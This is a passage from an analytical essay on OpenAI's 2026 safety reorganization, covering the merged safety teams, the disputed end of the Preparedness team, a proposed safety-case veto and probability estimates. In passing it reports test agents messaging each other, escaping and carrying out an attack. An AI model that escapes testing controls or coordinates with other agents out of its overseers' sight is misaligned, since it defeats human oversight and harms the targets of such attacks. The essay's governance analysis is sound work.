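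Besides looking for markers that are hard to copy, an outsider can give more weight to evidence a lab doesn't control, such as sworn testimony. It also helps to ask for a different detail each time, such as who ran the biology tests for the latest launch. A lab where someone has that job can answer quickly, but one that has prepared only for the usual questions will struggle.

### The July merger and the August report

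Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the July change in a staff memo that the Wired reporter Zeff saw. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese. Chen explained that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack later that month, so the merger probably wasn't a response to it.

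The second change is the disputed one. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and split its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to studying self-improving AI. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

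On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

Both sides agree that separate senior people are responsible for separate risks, and neither claims that the work has stopped. They disagree about whether these people are still a team, and both could be right by their own definitions. Someone who manages the whole group may consider it a team, while a reporter who has learned that its leader has moved and its members sit in different departments may not.

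The reporting line described in OpenAI's reply is more useful than the denial. TNW's original article warned that people inside the teams shipping the product now made the decision about a dangerous model. That is less worrying if the risk leads answer to the head of safety, but some concern remains because a lead could answer to Jain for risk assessments and to a research manager for everything else. The spokesperson's statement doesn't rule this out.

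The label has spread regardless. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public database, states the dissolution as fact and omits the denial. The articles by TNW and CTech both rely on the Financial Times, and the entry probably does too, so together they add little to what the newspaper reported. Someone who found all three might still mistake them for separate confirmations.

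### Following the tasks

The three subjects in OpenAI's reply match the three risk areas in its Preparedness Framework, so each kind of dangerous-capability test appears to have an owner. OpenAI hasn't named the owners, though Scandinaro's new subject suggests he may be one of them.

It is harder to find out who combines the results. The Safety Advisory Group needs a single account of what a model can do, and some dangers don't fit within one subject. In May, for example, staff noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages. This was not a biological danger, and it became an obvious cybersecurity problem only when the agents attacked something. Someone who could see all the tests would have been best placed to understand it. Under the new arrangement that person may be Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety work.

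The leadership of the Safety Advisory Group received much less attention than the Preparedness team, although the group is closer to the release decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had consolidated governance of preparedness work under the group, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, Axios reported. It isn't publicly known whether she was still chair when she left, or who chairs the group now. The group still existed in October, since Korbak and colleagues, the three dismissed safety researchers, addressed their open letter to it.

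Safety reporting also lost its leader when David Robinson resigned. He had led the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The reports are public, so outsiders can compare later ones with his.

### The rules that stayed the same

Chen made the merger by memo and could reverse it with another. Several documents with more force govern OpenAI's releases. The strongest are the agreements with California and Delaware, followed by the legally enforceable Frontier Governance Framework. There is no public sign that OpenAI amended either to fit the reorganization. The Safety and Security Committee kept its power to halt a launch. Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Zico Kolter, described the committee's subject as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", so the committee could have asked for a list of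 who was taking over each task, but it is unknown whether it did.

The table answers the six questions for the July and August changes together.

| Question | Before July 2026 | After the changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses safety leaders? | Unknown whom Heidecke reported to. The chief executive picks the Safety Advisory Group | Jain reports to Glaese. The chief executive still picks the group | Unknown, possibly a loss of independence |
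| Who can undo the arrangement? | Management | Management | None |
| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive, the board and its safety committee | The same | None known |
| Who can investigate? | A Preparedness team with one leader | Separate leads under Jain, with unknown numbers of staff | Unknown |
| Who can change or waive the rules? | The chief executive, unless the board reverses it | The same | None known |
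| Has anyone used the power at a cost? | The committee requested two delays, on unknown dates | OpenAI slowed training in August and cancelled a release in September | More known cases, for unknown reasons |

### A loss of independence or an earlier say

On the pessimistic reading, OpenAI weakened the people most likely to object to a launch. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports critics' argument that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately. Glaese has to weigh research progress against safety, and she can settle conflicts between them before anyone outside her department hears of them. With a separate head of safety, someone more senior would have had to hear the disagreement before safety was overruled. The company was also cutting back before a stock market listing, which made it a bad time for a department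 to slow things down.

The optimistic reading starts from the weakness of the old structure. Months before the agents escaped, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about poor security, and executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation in The Straits Times, 2026). In late July, when by all accounts the Preparedness team still existed, outside experts were already arguing that the models behind the attack might have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own rules required a halt (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The failure also happened during testing, long before a separate safety team would normally review a launch, so an executive responsible for both research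 and safety might have been better placed to stop it.

Chen and Robinson both point to the fast pace of releases, but they disagree about what to do. Chen justified the merger by saying that release cycles had become much shorter. Robinson complained after leaving that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. If he is right, a new reporting line won't help much unless the person in charge is willing to slow the schedule.

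About a week after the Preparedness team was reportedly ended, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its work on Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7. The reorganization deserves little credit for the slowdown, since people who had worked under the old structure had presumably designed the tests. But the slowdown does show that OpenAI could still recognize a dangerous model and act on the test results.

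Pressure from employees may have mattered more than either structure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Employees had threatened to leave in 2023 to get their chief executive reinstated, and the same threat could have helped bring about the 2026 pause.

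### The veto proposed in September

On September 28 OpenAI published reinforcement learning guidelines that could matter more than the merger. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the process. Before starting or continuing a major run, the training team writes a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe enough. A colleague from outside the effort then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument. Several senior people review the safety case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can also read the safety case.

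If OpenAI follows these guidelines, the head of safety gains a power she isn't known to have had, at a stage launch reviews don't cover. But Jain's manager is a vice president of research and may be responsible for the run Jain wants to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that senior research leaders should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give Glaese or her colleagues some reason to welcome an objection.

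OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers it dismissed in October, had co-led its safety cases program. Her dismissal is a reason to look for the first completed safety case before counting the veto as a working power, though it doesn't show that the program has stalled.

### A provisional verdict

As of December 5, 2026, the July merger seems slightly more likely to be substantive than cosmetic, with a probability of about 60%. This estimate comes from a rough calculation, again with invented numbers. If labs move their head of safety under a research executive in 50% of substantive changes and 25% of cosmetic ones, such a move raises the probability from 50% to 67%. OpenAI also seems to have left its written rules alone. If, among changes that include such a move, labs do this in 60% of the substantive cases and 90% of the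 cosmetic ones, the probability falls to 57%. Heidecke's departure and Jain's interim title add almost no evidence, because they belong to the same event as the new reporting line.

If the merger was substantive, it more likely reduced the head of safety's independence than increased it, though an earlier say in training could partly make up for that. The odds are closer to even for the reported end of the Preparedness team, because little is known about who now combines the results. There is perhaps a 5% chance that either change altered the formal power to stop a release.

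Two predictions would help to test this verdict by June 30, 2027:

- OpenAI's safety report for its next major model will cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement in at least as much detail as the report on GPT-6 Astra (80%). A thinner report would suggest that the Preparedness work has dispersed.
- A document, sworn testimony or a statement by OpenAI will show that the head of safety stopped or delayed a training run that a research executive wanted to continue (10%). Labs rarely publish such disputes, so silence would mean little, but one confirmed case would be strong evidence that the veto works.

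TNW proposed a different test, whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers it. OpenAI passed in September, when it announced that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But the test measures candor more than power, since a chief executive who faces no check can also announce a pause.

The fact most likely to change the verdict is whom Heidecke reported to before July. If he reported directly to Sam Altman, the merger put a layer of research management between the head of safety and the person who decides on releases, and the probability of a substantive loss should rise to around 80%. If he already reported to Chen, the merger mostly replaced one research executive with another, and the probability should fall below 50%. It would also help to know who chairs the Safety Advisory Group, particularly if that person also runs a research or product team.

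Some of these answers may become public without OpenAI's cooperation. The company has confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and its public prospectus, which investors can sue over, will have to describe its management. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could also make public the full July memo and the emails of the people who argued about it.
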